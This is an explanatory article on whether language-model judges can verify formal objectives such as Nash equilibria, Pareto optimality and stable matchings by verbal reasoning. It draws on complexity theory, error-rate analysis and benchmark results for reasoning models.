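# Can language model judges reliably check formal objectives by verbal reasoning?

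## What is a formal objective, and what does it mean to check one in words?

A formal objective is a criterion defined exactly enough that, given complete data, every outcome either meets it or does not. One example is that a timetable must obey all of its rules. Another is that no change to a deal between two firms could help one firm without hurting the other. Developers now give such objectives to AI agents, systems in which a language model takes many actions in a row to complete a task. Someone then has to check whether the agent met the objective.

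One way to check a formal objective is to write a programmatic checker, a program that computes the verdict from structured data such as a table of payoffs. The program implements a specification, the exact statement of what counts as success. The other way is to ask a language model judge, which reads a description of an outcome or a record of what an agent did and gives a verdict or a score. Verbal checking means that the judge reaches its answer by reasoning alone, written out or internal, without running code or a solver.

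### The objectives

The simplest formal objective is constraint satisfaction, which requires an outcome to obey every rule on a list. Graph colouring is a standard example. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) calls a colouring of a network proper when any two linked points have different colours. A witness is a single item that proves a violation by itself, such as a link with red at both ends.

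Pareto optimality compares an outcome with its alternatives. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), which examines negotiation between AI agents, uses the usual definition. One deal Pareto dominates another if at least one party scores strictly better under it and no party scores worse. A deal is Pareto optimal if no feasible deal dominates it, and the set of all such deals is the Pareto front. A Pareto optimal deal can be unfair. For example, giving every item to one person who values them all is Pareto optimal, because any change would make that person worse off.

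A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash defined it in 1950, and in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues call it game theory's default solution concept. One player who would gain by changing strategy alone is enough to show that a set of strategies is not an equilibrium. Because the definition covers only changes by a single player, an outcome can be an equilibrium even though all the players would gain by moving together.

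Stable matching concerns two groups whose members rank each other, such as doctors and hospitals. A blocking pair is two members who prefer each other to their assigned partners, and a matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. Suppose two doctors, Ann and Ben, both prefer the city hospital to the rural one, each hospital has one post, and both hospitals prefer Ann. Assigning Ann to the rural hospital and Ben to the city hospital is unstable, because Ann and the city hospital prefer each other to their assigned partners. The theory has had much practical use, and Alvin Roth and Lloyd Shapley won the 2012 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on stable allocations and market design, as Tamer Başar recalls in the interview *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*.

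An allocation of items is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle above their own. Hsu gives an example with three people and three items. The first person values the items at 1, 2 and 0, the second at 0, 1 and 2, and the third at 2, 0 and 1. If each person gets the item with their own number, everyone has an item they value at 1, which is a third of the value they place on all three items. But the first person envies the second, because they value the second person's item at 2. The allocation is also not Pareto efficient, because everyone would have an item they value at 2 if the first person got item two, the second got item three and the third got item one.

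The last formal objective is the optimality of a plan or solution. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal is achieved at the end. It is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower value of the quantity being minimized, such as distance. Validity and optimality need separate checks because a delivery route can visit every address and still be ten kilometres longer than necessary.

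A single counterexample shows that any of these objectives is not met, but to confirm that one is met, a judge has to rule out counterexamples among all the relevant rules, deviations, pairs or alternatives. The number to check varies enormously between objectives. Most direct tests of language model judges concern matchings, plans, constraints and agent tasks, and fewer concern Pareto optimality and equilibrium.

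### One game, two tests

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of its payoffs. A player gets the highest payoff for defecting against a cooperator (5), followed by mutual cooperation (3), mutual defection (1), and cooperating against a defector (0).

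Here is a verbal check of mutual defection. Each player receives 1. If Row alone switches to cooperation, Row's payoff drops to 0, and the same is true for Column. Neither player gains by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Under mutual cooperation, each player would receive 3, so both would be better off. Mutual defection is therefore not Pareto optimal, and mutual cooperation is the witness.

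The same two checks as pseudocode:

```
is_equilibrium(a, b):
    for each move x open to Row:
        if row_payoff(x, b) > row_payoff(a, b): return NO, x
    for each move y open to Column:
        if column_payoff(a, y) > column_payoff(a, b): return NO, y
    return YES

is_pareto_optimal(outcome):
    for each other outcome o:
        if nobody is worse off in o and somebody is better off:
            return NO, o
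    return YES
```

The two versions have the same content, but the loops visit every move and every outcome, whatever the numbers are. Someone writing the check in prose could consider Row's options and forget Column's. That omission would be obvious in a game this small, but not in one where each player has forty moves.

The code gives the opposite result for the remaining three cells, which are Pareto optimal but not equilibria. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The two lopsided outcomes are Pareto optimal because any change would leave the player who has 5 with less, but neither is an equilibrium because the player with 0 can get 1 by defecting. So the game's only equilibrium is also the only outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. A judge that took both terms to mean something like "a good, stable result" would get every cell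 wrong on one of the two tests.

Even here the verdict depends on what counts as a feasible alternative. The pseudocode compares four outcomes, but players may also be able to randomise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, mutual cooperation remains Pareto optimal when players can randomise if its payoff is at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. That condition holds in this game, since 3 is more than 2.5. If the 5 is raised to a 7, mutual cooperation is still Pareto optimal among the four outcomes. But if each player independently cooperates with probability 0.8, each expects about 3.08, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is no longer Pareto optimal once randomising is allowed. Each verdict is correct for its own specification, so a judge that picks the wrong specification can reach the wrong verdict even if its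 calculations are correct.

### What the judge can see and do

LLM judges work under different conditions, though people often overlook this. Three settings need separate treatment because a wrong verdict means something different in each.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a judge that is given the payoff table has all the information it needs, so if it gets the answer wrong, its reasoning failed. This setting, verbal checking with full data, bears most directly on whether language models can verify formal objectives in words.

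A tool-using judge may write and run code, or query an environment, before it gives its verdict. Given the same table, it could write the dozen lines above, run them and report the result. Its success would then show that the model can translate a problem into a program, a useful skill but a different one from working through the cases in text.

In the remaining setting, the judge sees only part of the data. For example, in the negotiation game that García and colleagues studied, six parties bargain over five issues in the building of a sports complex, and each party has a private sheet of scores for the options. The researchers hold all six sheets, so they can check whether each final deal is on the Pareto front. A judge that reads only the conversation can't check this because it doesn't have the scores. It may still guess quite well, since names like "Environmental League" make the parties'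 preferences fairly clear. Whether its verdict is right or wrong is therefore little, if any, evidence of how well it reasons.

Comparisons that change several of these conditions at once are hard to interpret. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, describes one such comparison on AI coding tasks. A single model that saw only the final outputs disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 31% of the time, while an agent judge that could follow the intermediate steps and use tools disagreed 0.3% of the time. The agent had both more data and more tools, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

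### Two ways to be wrong

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes an outcome that violates the criterion, and a false rejection when it fails an outcome that meets the criterion. The false acceptance rate is the share of violating outcomes that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of compliant outcomes that it fails.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two, and it is very misleading when most cases have the same answer, as they often do with formal objectives. Suppose each player in a two-player game has ten moves, and exactly one of the 100 combinations is an equilibrium. A judge that always answers "not an equilibrium" is right 99% of the time but never finds the equilibrium. A second judge always recognises the equilibrium and wrongly accepts only 5% of the other combinations. Its accuracy is lower, about 95%, but it is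 the better judge. Even so, only one of the roughly six combinations it accepts will be an equilibrium.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem using two working judges and 1,000 labelled cases, of which 83 were violations. The last row below adds an imaginary judge that accepts every case.

| Judge | Violations caught (of 83) | Good cases wrongly failed (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
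|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 92% | 50% |

Of the three, the one that does nothing has the highest accuracy. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of good cases passed, so the mix of cases does not affect it. Weighting the two kinds of error equally is a choice, though. When a false acceptance is much worse than a false rejection, as it would be for a safety constraint, the two separate rates are more informative than any average of them.

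In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those two rates would be about 91% accurate while accepting three quarters of the invalid feedback. These rates do not carry over to equilibria or timetables, because the validity of feedback is a matter of expert judgment and not a formal objective, but high accuracy can hide the same weakness there when invalid cases are rare.

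The two error rates also distort any score that someone builds from a judge's verdicts. Write *a* for the false acceptance rate, *r* for the false rejection rate and *θ* for the true share of successes. The share that the judge passes is then, on average,

*θ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *θ*)*a*.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the case of *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1. An agent that actually succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 42% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 87% of the time. The judge overstates success rates below 75%, where the two errors cancel out, and understates those above it. Anyone who knows both rates can correct the observed success rate by subtracting *a* and dividing the result by 1 − *a* − *r*. Estimating *a* and *r* requires cases with known answers. Lee and colleagues get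 these from human labels, but for a formal objective a program can supply as many as needed.

### Where the judges came from, and why agreement is the wrong yardstick

Researchers first used language models as judges for questions that have no computable answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post. Human raters were slow and expensive, and it was extremely hard to write a rule-based program that could grade such answers. So they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Agreement was the right measure here because the judge had to predict human preference. It remains an important reference for validating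 judges, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

In the same experiments, GPT-4 also judged answers to ten mathematics questions, which do have right answers. It saw each pair of answers in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When the researchers had it first solve each question on its own and then gave it that solution as a reference, it accepted a wrong answer in 3.

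When a program can compute the true answer, a judge should be scored on accuracy rather than agreement with people. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by chance, measure how consistent two sources of labels are. Collot and colleagues point out that consistency is different from the accuracy a judge needs, and that correcting for chance has no purpose once the truth is available. People and judges can also make the same mistake, which then counts as agreement. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowd workers under time pressure may favour answers that are longer or merely sound plausible. They built a test of 350 answer pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong one. The test exposed a weakness that comparisons with human preferences had missed. GPT-4o, a successor to the model that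 had matched human experts on preferences, did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have improved a great deal since then, and *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists scores of around 90% on the same test for several models with publicly available weights.

Very high agreement is not a safe substitute either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined how often a statistical test on a judge's scores finds a difference between two equal systems. With rating-scale data and most of the common agreement measures, the risk of this error was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99.

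People have some good reasons for using judges even where a program could do the job. Programs need structured input, and language models mostly produce prose. When Tan and colleagues built their test, an automatic checker that matched text patterns failed some correct answers over small differences in formatting. They had a small language model read the answers too, threw out the cases where the model and the checker disagreed, and confirmed by hand that formatting was the cause. Judges also take less effort to set up, since somebody has to write and debug a checker for each new objective, while a judge needs a paragraph of instructions. A judge also returns its verdict with an explanation that a person can read.

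## How much work does each check take, and where does verbal reasoning go wrong?

The number of possible violations a judge has to rule out is a natural measure of how much work a check takes. The table gives this number for a judge that goes through the cases one by one.

| Objective | Cases to rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of constraints | one per constraint | 100 links in a graph colouring: 100 |
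| Equilibrium without randomising, two players with *m* moves each | 2(*m* − 1) | 40 moves each: 78 |
| Envy-free allocation, *n* people | *n*(*n* − 1) | 10 people: 90 |
| Stable matching, *n* agents per side | up to *n*² − *n* | 50 per side: 2,450 |
| Pareto optimal allocation, *n* people and *k* items | *n*ᵏ − 1 | 3 people, 10 items: 59,048 |
| Shortest delivery route, *k* stops | *k*! − 1 | 10 stops: 3,628,799 |

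Constraints and simple equilibria take little work to check. If a player has 40 moves, the judge only has to compare the current payoff with the payoffs of the 39 alternatives, holding the other player's move fixed. Randomised strategies take more arithmetic, because the judge first has to work out what each move earns on average against the other player's mixture. With 40 moves each, that means up to 3,200 multiplications. The judge can ignore randomised deviations, though, since a mixture of moves never earns more than the best move in it.

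With 50 doctors and 50 hospitals there are 2,500 possible pairs, 50 of which are in the matching. The judge has to check whether any of the other 2,450 is a blocking pair. If the doctor prefers the assigned hospital, the judge can skip checking the hospital's preference, but no method saves much work in the worst case. Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues proved in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014) that for *n* doctors and *n* hospitals, any method based on yes-or-no questions about preferences needs a number of questions proportional to *n*². This holds even if the method picks its questions at random, and even if it only has to tell stable matchings from ones that are far from stable. Checking the pairs one by one also takes a number of questions proportional to *n*².

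Checking Pareto optimality takes much more work. Each of ten items can go to any of three people, which gives 59,049 allocations, and ten more items raise the number to about 3.5 billion. There is probably no fast method that works in every case. De Keijzer (2008), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, proved that the test is coNP-complete when items can't be split and values are additive (a bundle is worth the sum of its items). In a coNP problem, every "no" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Here that proof is an allocation that dominates the one under test. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. De Keijzer's proof turns a logical formula into an allocation that is Pareto optimal exactly when nothing satisfies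 the formula. De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues published the result in *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division* (2009).

*Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2016) proves that testing for Pareto optimality is hard even with two people. Suppose Clara owns a painting worth 15 to her and 15.5 to David. David owns five smaller items that both of them value equally, at whole numbers that add up to 30. The only trade that could help one without hurting the other is the painting for small items worth exactly 15, because Clara loses if she gets less and David loses if he gives 16 or more. If the items are worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, that trade exists, since 8 and 7 make 15. If they are worth 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1, it doesn't, so the allocation is already Pareto optimal. A general test for Pareto optimality would therefore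 have to decide whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

These results concern the worst cases. A program can do the test quickly when the number of people is fixed and the values are small whole numbers. Aziz and colleagues also give fast tests for some restricted kinds of preference, such as when every value is one of two numbers. However, *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) proves that the two-person test stays hard even when the allocation is already envy-free.

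### One witness against all the alternatives

An example from Aziz and colleagues, with three people and five items, shows how much easier it is to refute Pareto optimality than to confirm it.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

At first, person 1 has items 2 and 4, person 2 has item 1, and person 3 has items 3 and 5. Their bundles are worth 10, 10 and 6. (The paper gives person 1's value as 12, an addition error that does not affect the conclusion.) If person 1 instead gets item 1, person 2 gets items 2, 3 and 5, and person 3 gets item 4, the values become 16, 11 and 6, so the first allocation was not Pareto optimal. Anyone who has the new allocation can confirm this with a few additions.

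The new allocation is Pareto optimal, and a short argument shows this without checking all 243 allocations one by one. To be no worse off, person 1 needs item 1, because the other four together are worth only 15 to them. Person 2 then needs at least three of the remaining four items to reach 11, and no three of them are worth more than that. This leaves at most one item for person 3, who can't do better than item 4. So nobody can gain without someone else losing.

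A judge that reasons in words can thus avoid enumeration if it finds the right argument. But finding it takes insight, and a gap is easy to miss. An argument that dealt only with persons 1 and 2 would have sounded just as convincing. A short argument also may not exist. If every Pareto optimal allocation had a short proof of optimality, every coNP problem would have short proofs for "yes" as well as "no", which most theorists doubt.

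A certificate is evidence supplied with an outcome that lets a judge confirm, with little work, that the outcome is correct. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) describes a certificate for allocations that gives each person a positive weight. The judge multiplies each person's values by their weight and checks that every item belongs to someone with the highest weighted value for it. If so, the allocation has the highest possible weighted total. Any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise that total, so no such change exists. With three people and ten items, the judge looks at 30 numbers instead of 59,049 allocations.

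These weights prove more than Pareto optimality requires, because they also rule out improvements in which people share items. Some allocations that are Pareto optimal among whole-item allocations therefore have no such certificate. One example is Clara and David's allocation with items worth 9, 9, 9, 2 and 1. If they could split a 9, Clara could trade the painting for exactly 15 and David would gain. Allowing sharing is a small change to the specification, but it makes an intractable check fast, even without a certificate. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's method looks for profitable cycles of trades in time proportional to *nk*(*n* + *k*) for *n* people and *k* items.

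Optimization problems often have certificates called dual solutions. Suppose a bakery earns 3 on each loaf and 2 on each cake, and can bake at most four things a day, of which at most three are loaves. Three loaves and one cake earn 11. To prove that no plan earns more, double the first limit and add the second:

2(loaves + cakes) + loaves ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, so 3 × loaves + 2 × cakes ≤ 11.

The multipliers 2 and 1 are the dual solution, and they let the judge check the plan without comparing it with every other plan. For problems with yes-or-no choices, such as delivery routes, the best bound of this kind often doesn't match the value of the best solution, and closing that gap takes more work.

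Best-response values likewise reduce the work of checking in games with several turns. Against fixed opponents, a player who faces ten two-way decisions has 1,024 complete plans. If a table lists the most the player can still earn from each decision point, the judge can confirm each entry from the entries directly after it, which takes ten small comparisons in total, and then check that the player's strategy earns the value at the start. The values save no work in a game with a single simultaneous move, because the judge has to look at every move to confirm the best value.

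### How small errors add up

Suppose a judge tests all 2,450 pairs of a stable matching and gets each test right with probability 0.999. If the errors are independent, it gets every test right with probability 0.999²⁴⁵⁰, or about 9%. In the other 91% of cases, it wrongly reports at least one blocking pair and rejects the stable matching. The same judge would get all 78 comparisons for a 40-move equilibrium right about 92% of the time. To have a 90% chance of checking the matching without error, it could make only about one error in 23,000 tests.

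Slips of this kind hardly ever cause a false acceptance. If the matching has one blocking pair, the judge accepts it only by missing that pair and raising no false alarm on any other, which happens less than once in 10,000 attempts. Skipping cases causes false acceptances instead. A judge that tests 500 of the pairs at random without error, and accepts if it finds nothing, never rejects a stable matching but misses a lone blocking pair about 80% of the time. The balance between false rejections and false acceptances can therefore hint at whether a judge is miscalculating or skipping cases.

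Real errors are unlikely to be independent. One misread preference list can spoil many of the 49 tests that involve the same doctor. If errors came only in whole blocks of 49, with the same average error rate, the chance of a flawless check would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Tests also differ in difficulty, since comparing a first choice with a last choice is easier than comparing the 23rd with the 24th. But a model may also lose its place as its text gets longer, which makes errors more common towards the end. The 9% is therefore only an illustration of the scale of the problem, and any particular model may do better or worse.

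Re-checking can correct many false alarms. The judge in the example wrongly flags two or three pairs on average, and it can re-check just those. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, the chance of wrongly rejecting a stable matching falls from 91% to about 0.2%. But if half the false alarms remain because the judge misreads the same list in the same way, it still rejects about 71% of stable matchings. Missed blocking pairs are harder to correct because they were never flagged, so the judge has to repeat the whole check to find them.

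### What a transformer can compute

The calculation above assumes that the judge works through a list one item at a time. Whether a language model can do this depends on its architecture. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed number of layers and then output one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel, combining information from different positions. The number of layers is the same for five doctors as for five thousand, so the model can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it outputs the next token.

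*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that, under a common assumption about numerical precision, everything a transformer can decide in one pass lies in TC⁰. This is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote. The basic proof replaces each layer of the transformer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. If standard conjectures hold, the problems outside TC⁰ include deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, and tracking the state of a machine that changes state with every symbol it reads (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*).

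This limit is less of an obstacle for many formal objectives, because their checks split into independent parts. The 2,450 pair tests do not depend on one another, so a circuit can run them all at once and then check that no pair is blocking. The same is true of a list of constraints or a set of payoff comparisons. A transformer could therefore do these checks in one pass if its width can grow with the input. However, a trained model has a fixed width, and training may never produce the right circuit.

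Answering in one pass limits a model more when each step depends on the one before, as in a plan that repeatedly swaps the contents of several containers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), models had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers.

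Written intermediate steps, or chain of thought, remove this barrier because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text works as a memory. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model can take. The model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but it can follow any finite-state machine if the number grows in proportion to the input. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). The construction behind this result has the transformer imitate a simple computer, one step per token.

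Every check listed above Pareto optimality in the table is in P, so a judge that reasons for long enough can do it in principle. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) points out that NP-hard problems can't be solved with chains of thought of polynomial length unless P equals NP. The same argument applies to coNP-complete problems, such as checking Pareto optimality with indivisible items, so on the worst instances the length of the judge's reasoning would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

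Even easy problems may need longer reasoning as the input grows. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer where only a limited amount of information can flow into each new token, three problems need a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. One of the three is a search for a witness, in this case two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, make a multiple of a given number. The proofs construct two inputs that have different answers but give the model the same information at every step of a short chain, so it must get one of them wrong. In their experiments, the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in line with input size, and a tight limit on reasoning hurt performance substantially. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves similar bounds for other algorithmic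 problems in a different model. Much higher bounds would be very hard to prove, because proving them would also settle long-standing questions about ordinary computers.

As a rough estimate, suppose a judge writes 20 tokens for each pair test. Checking a matching with 50 agents per side then takes 49,000 tokens. With 200 per side it takes almost 800,000, about three times the 256,000-token limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example of how much text a model can take in. A judge that writes only three paragraphs about the smaller matching has not tested every pair in writing. It may have done some tests in parallel within single passes, checked only a few suspicious pairs, or relied on a general impression.

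The positive results describe the best possible transformer, with parameters set by a mathematician. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting these results with the behaviour of trained models a central challenge. The theory can show that some checks are impossible at a given length of reasoning, but not that a given judge does the rest correctly.

### Is checking easier than solving?

A common argument for language model judges is that checking an answer is easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three versions of it. A model may recognise a fact it can't recall, or prefer prose it couldn't have written. The third version, the one that matters for formal objectives, is computational, and they trace it to the distinction between P and NP.

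There is good evidence that models can check answers they can't produce on some problems. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a graph exactly once. Given a true cycle and a false one for a new graph, the models scored the true one higher at least 98% of the time. One of the two types of model could also generate text, but it never produced a correct cycle. The researchers also proved that such a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. However, these models were trained specifically for this task, and comparing two candidates is easier than judging one alone.

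*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test of 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models solved problems from nine datasets and judged answers by reasoning in writing. Three datasets were synthetic: Sudoku, 4×4 matrix multiplication, and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical clauses. The other six covered school and competition mathematics, science, social science and common sense.

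The main measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then about 77% of the accepted answers are right, and the gain is 17 percentage points.

The datasets fell into two clusters. On Sudoku, 3SAT and the two mathematics datasets, the judges were accurate relative to how well models solved the problems, and the gains were larger. Matrix multiplication fell into the other cluster with the knowledge questions, where judging an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Lu and colleagues explain that Sudoku and 3SAT take exponential time to solve but only polynomial time to check, whereas there is no such shortcut for checking a matrix product.

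That explanation doesn't fit the experiment very well. The Sudokus had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT problems had at most eight variables, or 256 combinations to try. Exponential growth hardly matters at that size. A simpler explanation is that these checks are short lists of easy tests, with 27 rows, columns and boxes for a Sudoku and no more than eight clauses for 3SAT. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for checking large matrix products, which is to multiply both sides of the equation by a random vector and compare the results. It saves little work for 4×4 matrices, so the judges in this experiment had no easy way to avoid redoing the multiplication.

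Checking a solution is easier than finding one for equilibria, about as hard for stable matchings, and harder for Pareto optimal allocations. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding an equilibrium in randomised strategies, but checking one takes only the arithmetic described earlier. The standard algorithm for stable matching, by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, finds a matching in a number of steps proportional to *n*² at worst, and checking one takes about as long. As Aziz and colleagues note, giving each item to the person who values it most immediately produces a Pareto optimal allocation, while testing an allocation that someone else proposes is coNP-complete.

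The last comparison is a little unfair, because the solver can choose whichever optimal allocation is easiest to find and the judge can't. An allocation that follows this rule also comes with a certificate, since equal weights prove that it is optimal. A deal that two agents reach by haggling usually has no certificate. A completed Sudoku needs none, because the grid contains everything the judge has to inspect. The claim that checking is easier than solving is most reliable for objectives like Sudoku's, and least reliable when the verdict depends on alternatives that nobody has written down.

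Checking also becomes less useful when the judge resembles the solver. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions were similar to their own. Checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the judge and solver came from different model families. One likely reason is that strong reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of the two older families' solutions. A second look by the same model is therefore much less independent than the re-check in the matching example, and a model from another family is a better choice.

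A judge's ability to catch errors also depends on how strong the solver is. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges were less likely to recognise correct answers on harder problems and less likely to catch errors made by stronger solvers. If the same is true of formal objectives, a judge that is good at catching the mistakes of today's agents may miss more of them as the agents improve.

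## How accurately do judges recognise equilibria, stable matchings and efficient or fair outcomes?

The most direct evidence concerns stable matchings. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) gave seven language models a market's complete preference lists and a proposed matching, and asked whether the matching was stable. The models answered yes or no from the text alone.

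The markets had 10, 20 or 50 agents on each side, with 100 markets of each size. In half of the markets, every agent ranked the other side in a random order. In the other half, all the agents on one side shared the same ranking, called a master list, which leaves only one stable matching. For each market, the researchers computed the stable matchings that are best and worst for the proposing side. They also drew a random matching, and made a nearly stable one by swapping two agents' partners in a stable matching, trying different swaps until one produced exactly one blocking pair.

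This gave 1,050 questions, which fits a split of 300 random matchings, 300 with one blocking pair and 450 stable ones, because the best and worst stable matchings are the same when there is a master list. On that split, always answering "unstable" would be right 57% of the time. The table's last column gives each model's accuracy on 900 simpler questions about the same preference lists.

| Judge | Stability verdicts | Preference questions |
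|---|---|---|
| Always "unstable" | 57.1% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.8% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.0% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77.0% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 98.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 99.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models without special training in reasoning, called roughly 80% of the unstable matchings unstable, but also roughly 80% of the stable ones. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 50%, which is what a judge would get by always giving the same answer.

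The researchers read these models' answers and found many blocking pairs that didn't exist, largely because the models had misread the preference lists. Describing the check incorrectly can also produce false blocking pairs. Hosseini and colleagues' prose describes a search for a pair in which either agent prefers the other to their partner, although their pseudocode correctly requires both to do so. A judge that followed the prose would reject almost every stable matching, because at least one agent nearly always prefers someone else to their partner.

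The other five models, which were trained in reasoning, recognised random matchings as unstable with high accuracy but did significantly worse on matchings with one blocking pair or none. Random matchings are easy to reject. With 50 agents per side, about 95% of the agents in a random matching belong to at least one blocking pair, so a judge that checks a handful of agents will find one. In a matching with a single blocking pair, only two of the 100 agents belong to it.

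This makes the overall accuracies less impressive. A judge that rejected every random matching and accepted everything else without checking would be right on 750 of the 1,050 questions, or 71%. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B scored only four to six percentage points higher. If the stronger models got every random matching right, their accuracy on the 750 questions without random matchings was about 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for o3-mini. Those figures better indicate how these judges would do on the output of a competent agent, whose mistakes are more likely to be near misses than random matchings.

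The type of market had a fairly small effect. Some models, including o3-mini, recognised stable matchings significantly more often in markets with a master list, possibly because these markets have fewer distinct lists to misread.

### From single preferences to whole matchings

The preference questions tested the individual steps of a stability check. One type asked who held a given place on an agent's list, such as W5's fourth choice. Another asked whether an agent preferred one candidate to another, and the third asked whether an agent with a given partner would accept a proposal from someone else. Llama-3.3-70B got only 53% of these questions right, even though two of the three types need just a yes or no. A model that gets so many of these steps wrong can't reliably check a whole matching.

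Gemini 2.5 Pro got all but about three of the 900 questions right but misjudged 80 of the 1,050 matchings. Hosseini and colleagues attribute gaps like this to small errors compounding. That must be part of the explanation, but independent errors at a rate of three in 900 would produce a much worse result. A judge with that error rate would almost never get through the 2,450 pair tests of a 50-agent market without wrongly finding a blocking pair, so it would reject practically all of the 150 or so stable matchings of that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 80 errors in the whole test, so it must have accepted at least 70 of those stable matchings. Either its errors cluster, or it re-checks the blocking pairs it initially identifies, or it doesn't test every pair.

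Finding a stable matching was harder for these models than recognising one. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a stable matching in 68% of markets and o3-mini in 58%. The comparison makes the judges look better than they are, because guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a stable matching of 100 agents. In the 50-agent markets with random preferences, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8% of the time and the other six models never did.

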